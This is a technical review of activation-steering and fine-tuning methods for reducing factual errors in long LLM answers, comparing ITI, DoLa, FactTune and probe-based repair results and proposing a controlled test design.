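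RADIANT's 3.6-point gain on NQOpen is probably real, because with 3,600 questions the standard error of the difference is a little under one point. The TriviaQA gains are harder to interpret. The unsteered model scores 18.5% on NQOpen and 92.25% on TriviaQA. Both datasets consist of factual questions, and the gap seems too large to be explained by difficulty alone. The judge may have treated the two datasets differently.

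The NQOpen result makes it harder to attribute the small gains on LongFact to answer length. RADIANT removed about 4% of the errors on NQOpen and 7% to 8% on LongFact, so there is no sign that the benefit shrank further in long answers. But the LongFact figures are within the noise and come from different models, so length may still reduce the benefit. Asking Qwen2 short questions about the same LongFact objects would isolate the effect of length much better.

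Other work also suggests that the effect of steering depends on the subject. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates directions that mark truth across many domains from directions specific to one domain. It steers Llama-8B along each and tests the model on 1,024 short factual questions from SimpleQA. Most of the domain-specific directions made the model better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, while the general direction made it worse. The test measured the probabilities the model gave to supplied answers, so it does not show that the directions would improve a written biography. But it is evidence against the idea that one general truth vector will work for every subject, whatever questions the vector came from.

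Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *TruthFlow*, question whether one vector can suit every question, even within TruthfulQA. For each question, they computed the difference between Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations for correct and incorrect answers. Some of these differences followed the average direction, but many contradicted it. Their method trains a second network to predict a separate vector for each question and adds that vector to the activation of every token, so a LongFact answer would still get a single vector for all of its 80 or so claims.

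### An earlier test on biographies

A second experiment, in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2023), tested ITI on biographies as a baseline for the paper's own method. Zhang, Cui and colleagues took the steered Llama 2 chat model that the ITI researchers had released and scored its biographies with FActScore, using ChatGPT as the checker.

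| Model | Answered | Claims per answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat, unsteered | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat with ITI | 41.9% | 40.8 | 62.4% |

ITI made the model more willing to answer, but its biographies became shorter and slightly less precise. Correct claims per biography fell from about 29 to 25. About 76% of the net removed claims were correct, compared with 64% of the original claims, so deleting the same number of claims at random would have lost fewer correct ones on average.

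Part of the fall in FActScore may come from a change in who the biographies are about. The steered model answered 4.4 more prompts out of every 100, and a model that declines as often as this one probably declines prompts about the people it has the least information on. If the steered model still answered all the earlier prompts with the same precision, a precision of about 50% on the additional ones would explain the whole fall.

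The additional prompts cannot explain the shorter answers in the same way. Per 100 prompts, the unsteered model produced about 1,714 claims and the steered model about 1,710. If the earlier biographies had stayed the same length, the additional ones would have had to contain no claims. ITI therefore probably shortened biographies that the model was already writing. This fits a version of the caution hypothesis in which steering makes answers briefer, but not one in which it makes the model refuse more often.

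Here too, it is uncertain whether the released model's steering had worked in the first place. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions was 37.01%, compared with 37.62% for the unsteered model. They did not report its scores for written answers, where ITI usually does better. *DHI* (2026) gives identical FActScore figures for ITI, so it should not count as a replication.

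The method Zhang and colleagues propose raised FActScore from 63.8% to 66.3%, with slightly more claims per answer and a slightly lower response rate. It trains a copy of the model to make false statements and steers the original away from words the copy tends to choose, rather than steering activations. They trained the copy on 10,000 false answers to questions for TruthfulQA and on 3,500 false biographies for the biographies. They do not report how the version trained on questions performs on biographies, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on matching the training data to the task.

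### Newer models

These two experiments used three 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how a vector fitted on TruthfulQA affects long answers from a model released in 2025 or 2026. Direct tests of such vectors on long answers are rare, though others may exist. Recent steering research still relies heavily on short answers. For example, *TRACESTEER* (2026) develops steering for diffusion language models, which can fill in several parts of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Its evaluation follows TruthfulQA, with multiple-choice questions and written answers that a Qwen model judges for truth and informativeness.

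## Vectors fitted on checked claims and tested on biographies and medical answers

A vector fitted on trick questions may do little for biographies because trick questions are the wrong training data, or because steering cannot improve long answers much with any data. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, ran an experiment that helps to separate these explanations. They fitted ITI on individual claims from biographies and medical answers, labelled with FActScore's method, and tested it on more answers of the same kind. ITI was only a baseline for their own training method, but their paper appears to contain the fullest published count of correct and wrong claims with and without ITI. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, so the absolute scores are now of historical interest.

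### Fitting ITI on labelled claims

The data cover 463 well-known people and 295 common medical conditions. The prompts ask for a one-paragraph biography or put a question such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?". The procedure had five steps:

1. Have Llama 1 write 10 biographies of each person and six answers to each of six questions about each condition.
2. Fine-tune both models on such answers, right or wrong, so that they write in this format. The fine-tuned model is the unsteered model in the comparisons below.
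3. Have GPT-3.5 split the training answers into claims, and have a small Llama model check each claim against Wikipedia.
4. Fit ITI's probes on these claims and steer from the incorrect claims toward the correct ones.
5. Test on 125 people and 100 conditions that were not in the training data, with one question per condition.

Fitting on checked claims removes two of the mismatches between TruthfulQA and long answers, because the subject matter is right and each claim has its own label. ITI still fits its vectors on complete sentences, here written by GPT-3.5, and applies them to unfinished ones. The same kind of scorer supplies both the training labels and the final counts. If it tends to accept vague claims, the vector could make answers vaguer and the final counts would improve.

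Neither version of the paper gives the steering strength or the number of heads, so nobody can repeat the ITI runs exactly or tell how carefully Tian and colleagues tuned them.

### Results in the published version

The table shows the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer, and precision as published.

| Answers | Model | Unsteered: correct / wrong | ITI: correct / wrong | Change: correct / wrong | Precision |
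|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama 1 | 13.54 / 6.54 | 13.68 / 5.24 | +0.14 / −1.30 | 69.6% → 73.0% |
| Biographies | Llama 2 | 13.47 / 6.49 | 13.30 / 5.56 | −0.17 / −0.93 | 68.7% → 71.2% |
| Medical | Llama 1 | 9.96 / 6.86 | 10.25 / 7.96 | +0.29 / +1.10 | 60.0% → 53.8% |
| Medical | Llama 2 | 10.68 / 6.22 | 9.40 / 4.25 | −1.28 / −1.97 | 62.7% → 69.0% |

On biographies, ITI removed about one wrong claim per answer and left the number of correct claims almost unchanged. Llama 1 gained one correct claim in every seven biographies, too little to count as better recall. Correct claims made up 67% of Llama 2's claims before steering but only 15% of the net drop in claims, so ITI was far more selective than random deletion. It is unclear from the counts whether the model dropped the errors or made some of them vaguer.

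ITI shortened Llama 2's medical answers by more than three claims. Most of the net removed claims were wrong, but about 39% were correct. Precision rose by 6.3 points, ITI's largest gain in this version, but F1 fell slightly. With *K* at 17, about the length of the unsteered answers, F1 calculated from the average counts drops from 0.63 to 0.61. The steered answers are better if a wrong claim does more than about 0.65 times as much harm as a correct claim does good, and in medicine many readers would put that ratio well above 0.65.

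ITI made Llama 1's medical answers worse. It added 1.4 claims per answer, and only about a fifth of the added claims were correct. Labels from the right task therefore don't guarantee that steering will help, even with the same method and training conditions that improved Llama 2.

### Why precision differs from the ratio of the counts

Dividing the average number of correct claims by the average total number of claims does not always reproduce the published precision. For Llama 1's unsteered biographies, it gives 67.4% instead of 69.6%. The most likely reason is that the published figure, like FActScore, gives every answer equal weight. Suppose one answer has nine correct claims out of 10 and another has 10 out of 30. The average precision of the two answers is 61.7%, but 47.5% of all the claims are correct.

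The medical figures may also differ because of a relevance check. Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each claim was relevant to the question, and they counted a correct claim only if it was. They defined precision as a share of all extracted claims, so a true but irrelevant claim would lower precision without being counted as either correct or incorrect. They skipped this check for biographies because essentially every claim was about the right person.

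### The uncertainty in the counts

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these results. As a rough guide, suppose the number of correct claims varies between biographies with a standard deviation of 5, and the number of wrong claims with a standard deviation of 4. For 125 people, treating the steered and unsteered answers as independent:

standard error for correct claims = 5 × √(2/125) ≈ 0.63

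standard error for wrong claims = 4 × √(2/125) ≈ 0.51

With these spreads, the changes in correct claims (+0.14 and −0.17) are far too small to distinguish from noise. The drops in wrong claims are about 2.6 standard errors for Llama 1 and 1.8 for Llama 2. With the same spreads and 100 medical conditions, Llama 2's drop in wrong claims is about 3.5 standard errors, while Llama 1's increase is just under two. The spreads are assumptions, but under them the reduction in errors is much more likely to be real than any gain in correct facts.

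### The preprint's very different figures

In the preprint of the paper, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) described smaller test sets of 59 people and 50 conditions and reported much larger effects:

| Answers | Model | Unsteered: correct / wrong | ITI: correct / wrong | Precision | Correct share of the net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama 1 | 13.78 / 12.16 | 11.67 / 6.69 | 56.8% → 66.9% | 28% of 7.6 claims removed |
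| Biographies | Llama 2 | 12.19 / 5.19 | 18.50 / 5.75 | 70.1% → 76.0% | 92% of 6.9 claims added |
| Medical | Llama 1 | 10.75 / 6.31 | 8.91 / 5.16 | 63.0% → 63.3% | 62% of 3.0 claims removed |
| Medical | Llama 2 | 11.75 / 6.75 | 10.97 / 4.06 | 63.5% → 73.0% | 22% of 3.5 claims removed |

On these figures, ITI would have had a different effect in almost every case. It would have removed mostly false claims from Llama 1's biographies, but it would have cut claims from that model's medical answers almost at random, since 63% of the medical claims were correct before steering. Llama 2's biographies would have gained more than six correct claims each, along with about half an extra error. This is the only one of the four cases in which correct claims rose, and it would be the best available evidence that steering can make a model state facts it otherwise leaves out.

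That gain is absent from the published version, mainly because the steered model's results changed. With ITI, Llama 2 made 18.50 correct claims per biography in the preprint and 13.30 in the published version, while the unsteered model's figure rose from 12.19 to 13.47. Tian and colleagues added separate validation sets for the published version, so they may have tuned ITI again, but they do not explain the change.

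For Llama 1's biographies, the unsteered model's average number of wrong claims fell from 12.16 to 6.54 between the versions, while the steered model's fell only from 6.69 to 5.24. Much of ITI's apparent benefit in the preprint thus came from an unusually poor baseline. A few long, error-filled answers may have caused this baseline, and they would also explain why the average counts give a precision of only 53.1% when the published average is 56.8%. In a separate check on a small sample, Tian and colleagues found a FActScore of 66.9% for the same model, much closer to the later figure.

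The preprint's averages may also come from fewer answers than its test sets contain. Of the 44 average counts in its main table, 42 match a multiple of 1/32 rounded to two decimals. For example, 13.78 is 441/32 and 12.16 is 389/32. Only about a third of two-decimal numbers would match by chance, so each average probably covers 32 answers, though nothing in the paper confirms this or rules it out. Even with 32 answers, the standard error for correct claims would be about 1.25 under the earlier assumption, far too small to explain a gain of 6.3 that later vanished. Differences in tuning, decoding or scoring seem more likely explanations than an unlucky choice of people.

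The results for Llama 2's medical answers are the most consistent between the preprint and the published paper. In both, the answers became shorter, lost more wrong claims than correct ones, and gained precision. Anyone who cites this work as evidence about ITI should use the published figures and say so, because the preprint supports a stronger conclusion about recall.

### The "strict improvement" region

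Tian and colleagues plot each method by its wrong claims on one axis and its correct claims on the other. In the preprint, a shaded area marks what they call a strict improvement over the unsteered model:

*C*₁ > *C*₀ and *W*₁ < *W*₀

where *C* and *W* are the average numbers of correct and wrong claims, and 0 and 1 stand for the unsteered model and the method under test. This is a useful test because neither omission nor added length can satisfy it alone. Omission cannot add correct claims, and a longer answer cannot contain fewer errors unless the model also corrects or drops some.

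The region excludes some changes that most readers would welcome. The preprint's Llama 2 biographies gained 6.31 correct claims but fall outside the region because they also gained 0.56 wrong ones. The region also includes blurring, which is not an improvement in recall. Without confidence intervals, a method can fall inside the region by chance.

The preprint states that fine-tuning on FActScore's labels was the only method to achieve a strict improvement on both tasks. The published version makes this claim only for medical questions, perhaps because two other methods also achieved a strict improvement on biographies. The ordinary chat version of Llama 2, which Meta trained on human preferences, made 21.41 correct and 6.30 wrong claims per biography, a strict improvement by a margin of 0.19 wrong claims. ITI also achieved a strict improvement on Llama 1's biographies, with 0.14 more correct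 claims.

### Fine-tuning on the same labels

The method that Tian and colleagues propose uses the same kind of labels as their version of ITI, but it changes the model's weights. They score each of the 10 biographies of a training person by its share of supported claims, form all 45 possible pairs, and mark the better-scoring biography in each pair as preferred. They then train the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises this loss for each pair:

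loss = −log σ(β[log(π(*y*₊)/π₀(*y*₊)) − log(π(*y*₋)/π₀(*y*₋))])

Here *y*₊ is the preferred answer and *y*₋ the other one. π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability a frozen copy gives it, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β limits how far the model moves from the copy. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, compared with the copy.

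The researchers call the result FactTune-FS. In a second variant, FactTune-MC, the labels come from the model's own confidence instead of Wikipedia. They turn each claim into a question, sample 20 answers, and use the share that agree with the most common answer as the claim's score. The published counts are:

| Method | Biographies, Llama 1 | Biographies, Llama 2 | Medical, Llama 1 | Medical, Llama 2 |
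|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 13.68 / 5.24 | 13.30 / 5.56 | 10.25 / 7.96 | 9.40 / 4.25 |
| DoLa | 12.44 / 4.74 | 13.25 / 6.50 | 9.22 / 5.58 | 9.87 / 6.06 |
| FactTune-FS | 14.51 / 3.74 | 19.32 / 2.76 | 12.60 / 4.18 | 13.29 / 2.97 |
| FactTune-MC | 9.74 / 2.42 | 11.74 / 3.51 | 11.51 / 5.56 | 12.94 / 5.26 |

FactTune-FS increased correct claims and reduced wrong ones in all four cases. The largest change was in Llama 2's biographies, which had almost six more correct claims and nearly four fewer wrong ones. The preprint has the same pattern, with 17.06 correct and 2.00 wrong claims for these biographies.

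The people in the test were not in the training set, so the model must have drawn on facts stored in its weights before this training. This supports one part of the expression hypothesis, that models hold more correct information than they express. It also makes ITI's result less encouraging, because ITI used the same kind of labels and brought out hardly any of that information. Tian and colleagues attribute the advantage over ITI to optimising directly for factual statements instead of relying on a fixed internal "factuality" dimension.

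Some of the extra correct claims may be easy or repeated ones. In the paper, a tuned biography of the director Greta Gerwig names *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* as films she starred in, then names both again as films she wrote and directed. But people who checked 25 answers from each version of Llama 1 also found a rise in precision, so the scorer alone does not explain it. On biographies, they found that precision rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, compared with 66.9% to 92.1% by FActScore. On medical answers, they found a gain of about 18 points, compared with 27 by FActScore. Tian and colleagues did not have people check any steered answers.

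Precision can be misleading as a single measure. On Llama 1's biographies, FactTune-MC's precision was 81.9%, slightly above FactTune-FS's 81.2%, but its biographies contained a third fewer correct claims. They also contained fewer claims overall than the unsteered biographies, and nearly half of that net reduction was in correct claims.

Fine-tuning also transferred partly between the two tasks. Tian and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 on biographies and tested it on medical questions, where correct claims rose from 9.61 to 11.56 and wrong claims stayed at about 6.7. Training on medical answers raised precision on biographies from 77.4% to 79.6%, about half the gain from training on biographies. They did not test ITI's vectors across tasks in the same way, so their results don't show how much steering depends on matching the data to the task.

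GPT-4 judged ITI's answers more fluent than the unsteered model's in 57% of 100 comparisons, which is not clearly different from an even split. The figure for FactTune-FS was 33%. Garbled text is therefore unlikely to explain ITI's small effect.

### DoLa as a comparison

DoLa is a decoding method that chooses the next token by contrasting predictions from different layers of the same model. *DHI* describes it as based on the assumption that earlier layers encode less reliable information. DoLa needs no labelled claims for the task, so comparing it with ITI gives some idea of what the labels add.

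Results varied by model and task. On Llama 2's biographies, DoLa changed almost nothing, while ITI removed about one error. On Llama 1's medical answers, DoLa removed 1.28 wrong claims and 0.74 correct ones on average, and ITI made the answers worse. On Llama 2's medical answers, correct claims made up more than four-fifths of DoLa's net reduction in claims, and GPT-4 judged the DoLa answers more fluent than the unsteered model's in only 16% of comparisons.

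Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) later tested DoLa on biographies with the same two model families, again with mixed results. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, they prompted the models with examples instead of fine-tuning them first. With Llama 1, DoLa reduced wrong claims per biography from 16.92 to 13.70 and correct claims only from 7.70 to 7.46. With Llama 2, the counts per biography barely changed, but the share of prompts answered fell from 99% to 72%, so correct claims per 100 prompts fell from about 875 to 629.

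Zhang, Peng and colleagues also got a different result for confidence-based fine-tuning. It had made biographies shorter and more precise in the original experiment, but in their test Llama 1's correct claims rose from 7.70 to 10.98, its wrong claims rose from 16.92 to 21.33, and its FActScore hardly changed. They suggest that this may be because they used far fewer training prompts. They give no biography results for ITI, so their work can't be used to tell which version of the ITI figures is more accurate.

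Later fine-tuning studies still measure how much information answers contain as well as how accurate they are. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, report that training on sentence-level factuality scores lets models give more information without losing precision. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains models to meet a requested level of factuality in biographies and measures both the share of correct facts and the total number of facts. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (2024) leaves inference-time methods, which include steering, out of its comparisons on the grounds that they call the model several times for each answer. That objection doesn't apply to ITI, which shifts the activations by a fixed amount and needs no extra calls.

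## Damage from constant steering and ways to intervene less often

ITI removed about one wrong claim from each biography Llama wrote but made Llama 1's medical answers worse. One possible reason is that ITI adds the same vector at every token, even when the model was about to write the right word.

Suppose steering corrects a wrong claim with probability *c* and spoils a correct one with probability *s*. In an answer with *C* correct and *W* wrong claims, the expected change in correct claims is:

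*cW* − *sC*

Steering makes an answer more accurate only if *s*/*c* is below *W*/*C*, where *s* is the share of correct claims it spoils, *c* is the share of wrong claims it corrects, and *W* and *C* are the numbers of wrong and correct claims. The limit is therefore lower for more accurate answers. It is 43% for a biography with 21 correct and nine wrong claims, but 14% for Qwen2's LongFact answers, which had about 71 correct and 10 wrong claims. A vector that corrected a fifth of the errors in the LongFact answers would do net harm if it also spoiled more than about 3% of the correct claims.

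An error caused by steering can also lead to others, because the model bases each new sentence on the text it has already written. If steering changes the date it gives for Mary I's accession from 1553 to 1547, it may then misdate the reign of her half-brother, Edward VI, to match. A one-line answer usually ends before this can happen.

### Harm to answers that needed no help

Steering can damage even short answers. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) studied Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model that can answer the same question differently in different languages. This often happens when several answers are valid, as with the nationality of someone with two citizenships. Manev wanted the model to answer English questions as it would in Bulgarian, German or Spanish.

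For one set of vectors, Manev paired answers that the model gave only in English with answers it gave only in the other language. Each vector was the average difference in activations between the two, and Manev added it at every generated token. On the Bulgarian test subjects, the share of target answers rose from 21% to 36%, although this kind of test had only about eight subjects per language.

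Manev then tried the vectors on ordinary subjects outside the experiment, asking for one short answer ten times per subject. At the higher of two sampling temperatures, the Bulgarian vector worsened results for 182 subjects and improved them for 36, while the Spanish vector worsened them for 234 and improved them for 58. A split as uneven as 182 to 36 would be practically impossible if harm and benefit were equally likely.

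"Worsened" means that the mix of answers shifted, so these are not counts of new errors. The average shift was also small, with the share of target answers falling by about two percentage points across the steering tests. But telling the model to answer like a typical Bulgarian, German or Spaniard disturbed ordinary answers only about a fifth as much as steering did. Manev's results show that a vector can help the cases it was built for and still harm many others, but the vectors concern language preference, so the results don't show how many correct claims a truthfulness vector would spoil.

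### Invented facts and repetition in summaries

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested steering on longer text. Thirteen open models summarised chat conversations (SAMSum) in one sentence, news articles (NEWTS) in three, and scientific papers from arXiv in ten. The steering vectors changed the summary's topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability. None targeted truthfulness, so the results are evidence only about side effects.

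Each vector was the difference between average activations for texts with and without the property. The researchers multiplied it by strengths from −5 to 5, where 1 adds exactly that difference and negative values push the other way. To check their automatic measures, they had a language model rate 250 summaries from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the source and for fluency, apparently with the readability vector:

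| Strength | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Braun and colleagues place the serious damage at strengths beyond 2 in either direction, but on these ratings it starts at about 1.5. They report that the model first invents facts that suit the direction of steering, then at higher strengths repeats words associated with that direction. The ratings do not clearly show this order, since at a strength of 1.5 fluency had fallen by 0.29 and faithfulness by only 0.09. Toxicity vectors did damage at lower strengths, starting above 1, and steering damaged larger models less than smaller ones.

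The researchers also counted contradictions with the source by hand, in 25 news summaries per setting. Sentiment steering at −1.5 raised the count from 4 to 10 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 1 to 3 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Readability steering at the same strength raised the counts less, from 4 to 7 and from 1 to 2. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense, because making a summary of bad news cheerful often requires changing the facts, while simplifying it doesn't have to.

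One printed example concerns Finnair after the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine. Without steering, the small Llama model wrote that Finnair had backtracked on its claim not to fly in Ukrainian airspace, after people criticised its handling of the tragedy. When steered toward positive sentiment at 1.5, the model wrote that Finnair "was praised" for reassuring passengers and had expressed sympathy to Singapore Airlines. The praise fits the direction of steering, but naming the wrong airline doesn't and looks more like general disturbance.

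A truthfulness vector may not distort facts in the same way. ITI also measures steering strength in standard deviations and steers only a minority of attention heads, while Braun and colleagues shifted the residual stream, so their thresholds of 1.5 or 2 can't be used to judge whether ITI's 15 is too high. A model writing a summary also has the source text in its prompt, whereas a model writing a biography depends on what it has stored.

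### Fading, skipping and backtracking

A simple way to limit the damage is to let the steering strength fade as the answer grows:

α*ₜ* = αγ*ᵗ*

Here *t* is the number of tokens written so far and γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.98, the steering strength falls to about 13% of its starting value by the 100th token. Fading suits properties such as tone that are largely set by the opening words. It suits biographies less well, because their later claims tend to be less accurate and steering would be weakest there. The ITI experiments on biographies and LongFact kept the strength constant, so they don't show whether fading helps.

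Another option is to skip tokens that need no push. Braun and colleagues tested this on all three kinds of summary, including the ten-sentence ones. At each token, they measured how far the activation *a* had already moved from the average without the property, μ₋, toward the average with it, μ₊:

position = (*a* − μ₋) · (μ₊ − μ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|²

The position is 0 at the first average and 1 at the second, and the software added nothing when it was above 1. With a small Gemma model, skipping steering in this way reduced the loss of text quality but also weakened the intended effect, especially for readability. Braun and colleagues suggest that skipping helps when earlier steering has already pushed the text far enough. For truthfulness, the check would have to recognise that a claim is going wrong before the model finishes it. Using RADIANT's classifiers on long text presents the same difficulty.

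Flexible steering with backtracking (FASB) is meant to address that difficulty. It monitors the model's activations during generation and sets the steering strength according to how far they have strayed. The model may already have written wrong words by the time it detects this, so FASB goes back several tokens and regenerates them with steering. This could suit a biography, where it might return to the start of a doubtful date and leave the rest alone. But its published tests used TruthfulQA and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether repeated backtracking keeps a long answer accurate and coherent.

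### Choosing sites, flagging claims and training the effect in

Steering can also be confined to fewer places in the model. Generative Causal Mediation, a method from 2026, selects attention heads by measuring how much each contributes to the difference between two contrasting long responses, whereas ITI selects heads by how well they classify finished short answers. Tests of Generative Causal Mediation on refusal, flattery and writing style support using long responses to choose the heads, but they did not measure whether factual claims became more accurate.

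Probes can narrow the intervention to particular claims. In 2025, Han and colleagues reported in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* that small probes on a model's activations can flag unsupported claims in long answers. This is direct evidence about detection in long text, but flagging a claim does not provide the correct information.

CASAL, published in 2026, trains the effect of steering into the model's weights, so no intervention is needed during generation. The model learns to answer questions it can answer correctly and decline the others. This reduced hallucinations by 30 to 40% on short questions, but because the model also learns to decline, that figure does not measure better recall.

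### Features as Rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, combined probes with repair and tested the result on long answers. They used Gemma 3 12B and 999 test prompts from LongFact++, a larger set in the style of LongFact. The test prompts cover biography, medicine, law and citations, with an added instruction that asks for detail. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model writes an answer, and a probe marks which tokens belong to the same checkable claim.
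2. Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is unsupported. The software stops at the first claim that reaches 0.7.
3. In a separate prompt, the model sees the flagged claim and chooses to maintain, correct or retract it.
4. The software inserts the correction or retraction after the claim, and the model continues from there.

A typical insertion begins "...actually, let me check that" and then says what was wrong.

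This method differs from adding a truthfulness vector in almost every respect. The probes read activations but never shift them. The intervention is text that the reader can see, and it appears only after a flagged claim. The method also uses reinforcement learning to change the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Its results are therefore not evidence that a steering vector works.

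Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, check millions of claims from Gemma's answers with web search, and trained the two probes on the verdicts. They trained two more probes to predict whether a correction or retraction was good, and those predictions supplied most of the reward. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the model being trained to learn to get high rewards for bad corrections or retractions.

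The table gives averages per answer over three runs. The last column is the difference between the first two, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Claims | Unsupported | Supported or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.6 | 17.5 | 46.0 |
| Original, with interventions | 61.3 | 13.0 | 48.3 |
| Trained, no interventions | 63.4 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
| Trained, with interventions | 59.1 | 9.6 | 49.5 |

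Without any interventions, the trained model made 10% fewer unsupported claims than the original. The total number of claims barely changed, so omission alone cannot explain the reduction. The reduction was a side effect, because the training rewarded only repairs and never the first draft. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of repairs gave no such reduction in a single run. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of pairwise comparisons, so there is no sign that quality fell.

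Better recall would produce this pattern, but the figures do not prove that recall improved. The paper does not separate supported claims from those for which Gemini found too little evidence, and it does not match claims between the two models, so replacing a risky detail with a safer one would give the same numbers.

The paper's main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations for the trained model with interventions, each using the best of 32 candidate repairs. The trained model by itself accounts for 10 of the 58 points. Another 35 come from fewer unsupported claims in text that contains interventions. The remaining 13 come from counting wrong claims as resolved if the model then corrects or retracts them, after subtracting the correct claims it alters by mistake.

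Interventions reduced the average number of claims from 63.6 for the original model to 59.1. Prasad and colleagues think the model becomes more cautious after its own corrections appear in the text. The inserted text may also use up part of the answer's token limit. But unsupported claims fell by eight and the total by only four and a half, so the other claims increased by about three and a half. Some of these additional claims may come from the corrections, because Gemini scores the inserted text too.

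The repairs added fewer correct facts than the headline result implies. The probes caught about 5.4 of the 9.6 unsupported claims in each answer. The model corrected 22% of the caught claims (about 1.2 per answer), retracted 36% (about 1.9) and mishandled the rest. The probes also flagged about 0.9 claims per answer that were not wrong, and the trained model altered practically all of them. Before training, it had kept 29% to 44% of such claims, but training did not reward it for keeping a claim. Subtracting the wrongly altered claims from the corrections leaves a net gain of about 0.3 correct claims per answer.

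The probes are nevertheless far more selective than a constant vector. They flagged 56% of the unsupported claims and a little under 2% of the others, which raises the tolerable ratio of *s* to *c* in the inequality for spoiled and corrected claims about thirtyfold. The weak point is repair, because the original model succeeded in only 15% of its attempts to correct wrong claims during data collection. This suggests that it often lacked the right fact or could not produce it.

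Altered text can still mislead the model here, as it can when steering with a vector. In about 3% of answers, a wrong intervention near the start derailed the rest. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model first made a valid correction. It then wrongly retracted a later claim, saying it knew of no such case, and spent the rest of the answer discussing the case and taking back what it had said.

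A comparison by Prasad and colleagues bears on the expression hypothesis. They sampled 256 repairs for each flagged claim from the original model, then selected one using either reward probes or the model's own written grades. About 34% of the truly unsupported claims were corrected or properly retracted using the probes, compared with only about 22% using the model's grades. The model's activations therefore held information about which repairs were good that was not reflected in its grades. That information helps to choose among repairs the model has already written, but it cannot supply a fact that none of them contains.

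## Designing a test that separates better recall from omission

The published experiments don't show whether the vector worked at all in the model under test. They also don't show whether the model corrected its errors or left them out. A new test can settle both questions if researchers finalize the vector before they score any long answers, then compare the steered answers with several alternatives.

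### Confirm the vector, then freeze it

The test starts with TruthfulQA. Researchers fit the vector on one part of the questions, choose its strength on a second and confirm the gain on a third. They should split the data by question, because each question has several reference answers and splitting by answer would put the same question in more than one part.

The part used for confirmation needs to be fairly large. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* uses a 10% subset of TruthfulQA, half for extracting the vector and half for evaluation. If that means a tenth of the 817 questions, about 41 are left for evaluation. A truth rate near 50% would then have a standard error of about 8 points, compared with about 3 points for 300 questions.

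Some vectors will fail at this stage, as ITI did on Gemma-2-2B in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. A vector that fails has produced no gain, so a test on biographies could not measure whether the gain transfers.

If the vector passes, the researchers record the model version, the heads or layers steered, the direction, the strength, and the tokens at which steering is applied. They also fix the prompt, the sampling settings, the scorer and the maximum answer length. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, note that most earlier steering studies stopped answers at fewer than 128 tokens; they allowed 256. LongFact answers can exceed a thousand tokens. If the limit cuts off the unsteered answers but not the shorter steered ones, the comparison will understate how much steering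 removed.

Fixing the steering strength before the test prevents a selection effect. Suppose none of ten strengths has any effect, and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 1 point. The best of the ten will appear to gain about 1.5 points on average, which is more than RADIANT gained in precision on LongFact. Deshpande and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their settings on held-out prompts.

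### Six arms

| Arm | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Unsteered model | Baseline |
| Model steered with the frozen vector | The effect under test |
| Model steered with a random vector of equal size | Would any disturbance do the same? |
| Unsteered model told to state only what it is sure of | Would an instruction do the same? |
| Unsteered answers cut to the steered claim count | Would deleting claims do the same? |
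| Model steered with a vector refitted on checked claims | Were trick questions the wrong training data? |

Huang recommends pushes of equal size in random directions as a control for generic disruption. With ITI, using a strength of 15 for both the truthfulness vector and a random vector can produce pushes of different sizes, because ITI multiplies the strength by how much the head's output varies along the chosen direction. Researchers should therefore match the length of the push in each head. They should also test more than one strength and several random vectors, since a single vector could be unusually harmful or harmless. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) ran its random-vector baseline at two strengths, although its task was generating software tests.

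A stricter control is to shuffle the true and false labels, refit the vector, and scale it to the original vector's length. The shuffled vector comes from the same texts and tends to follow directions in which the activations vary a lot, while a random vector may not. It is reasonable to credit the change to truthfulness only if the real vector beats both controls. *SteerCheck* (2026) studies what controls and calibration researchers need, for steering in general, before they attribute a change to a labelled direction.

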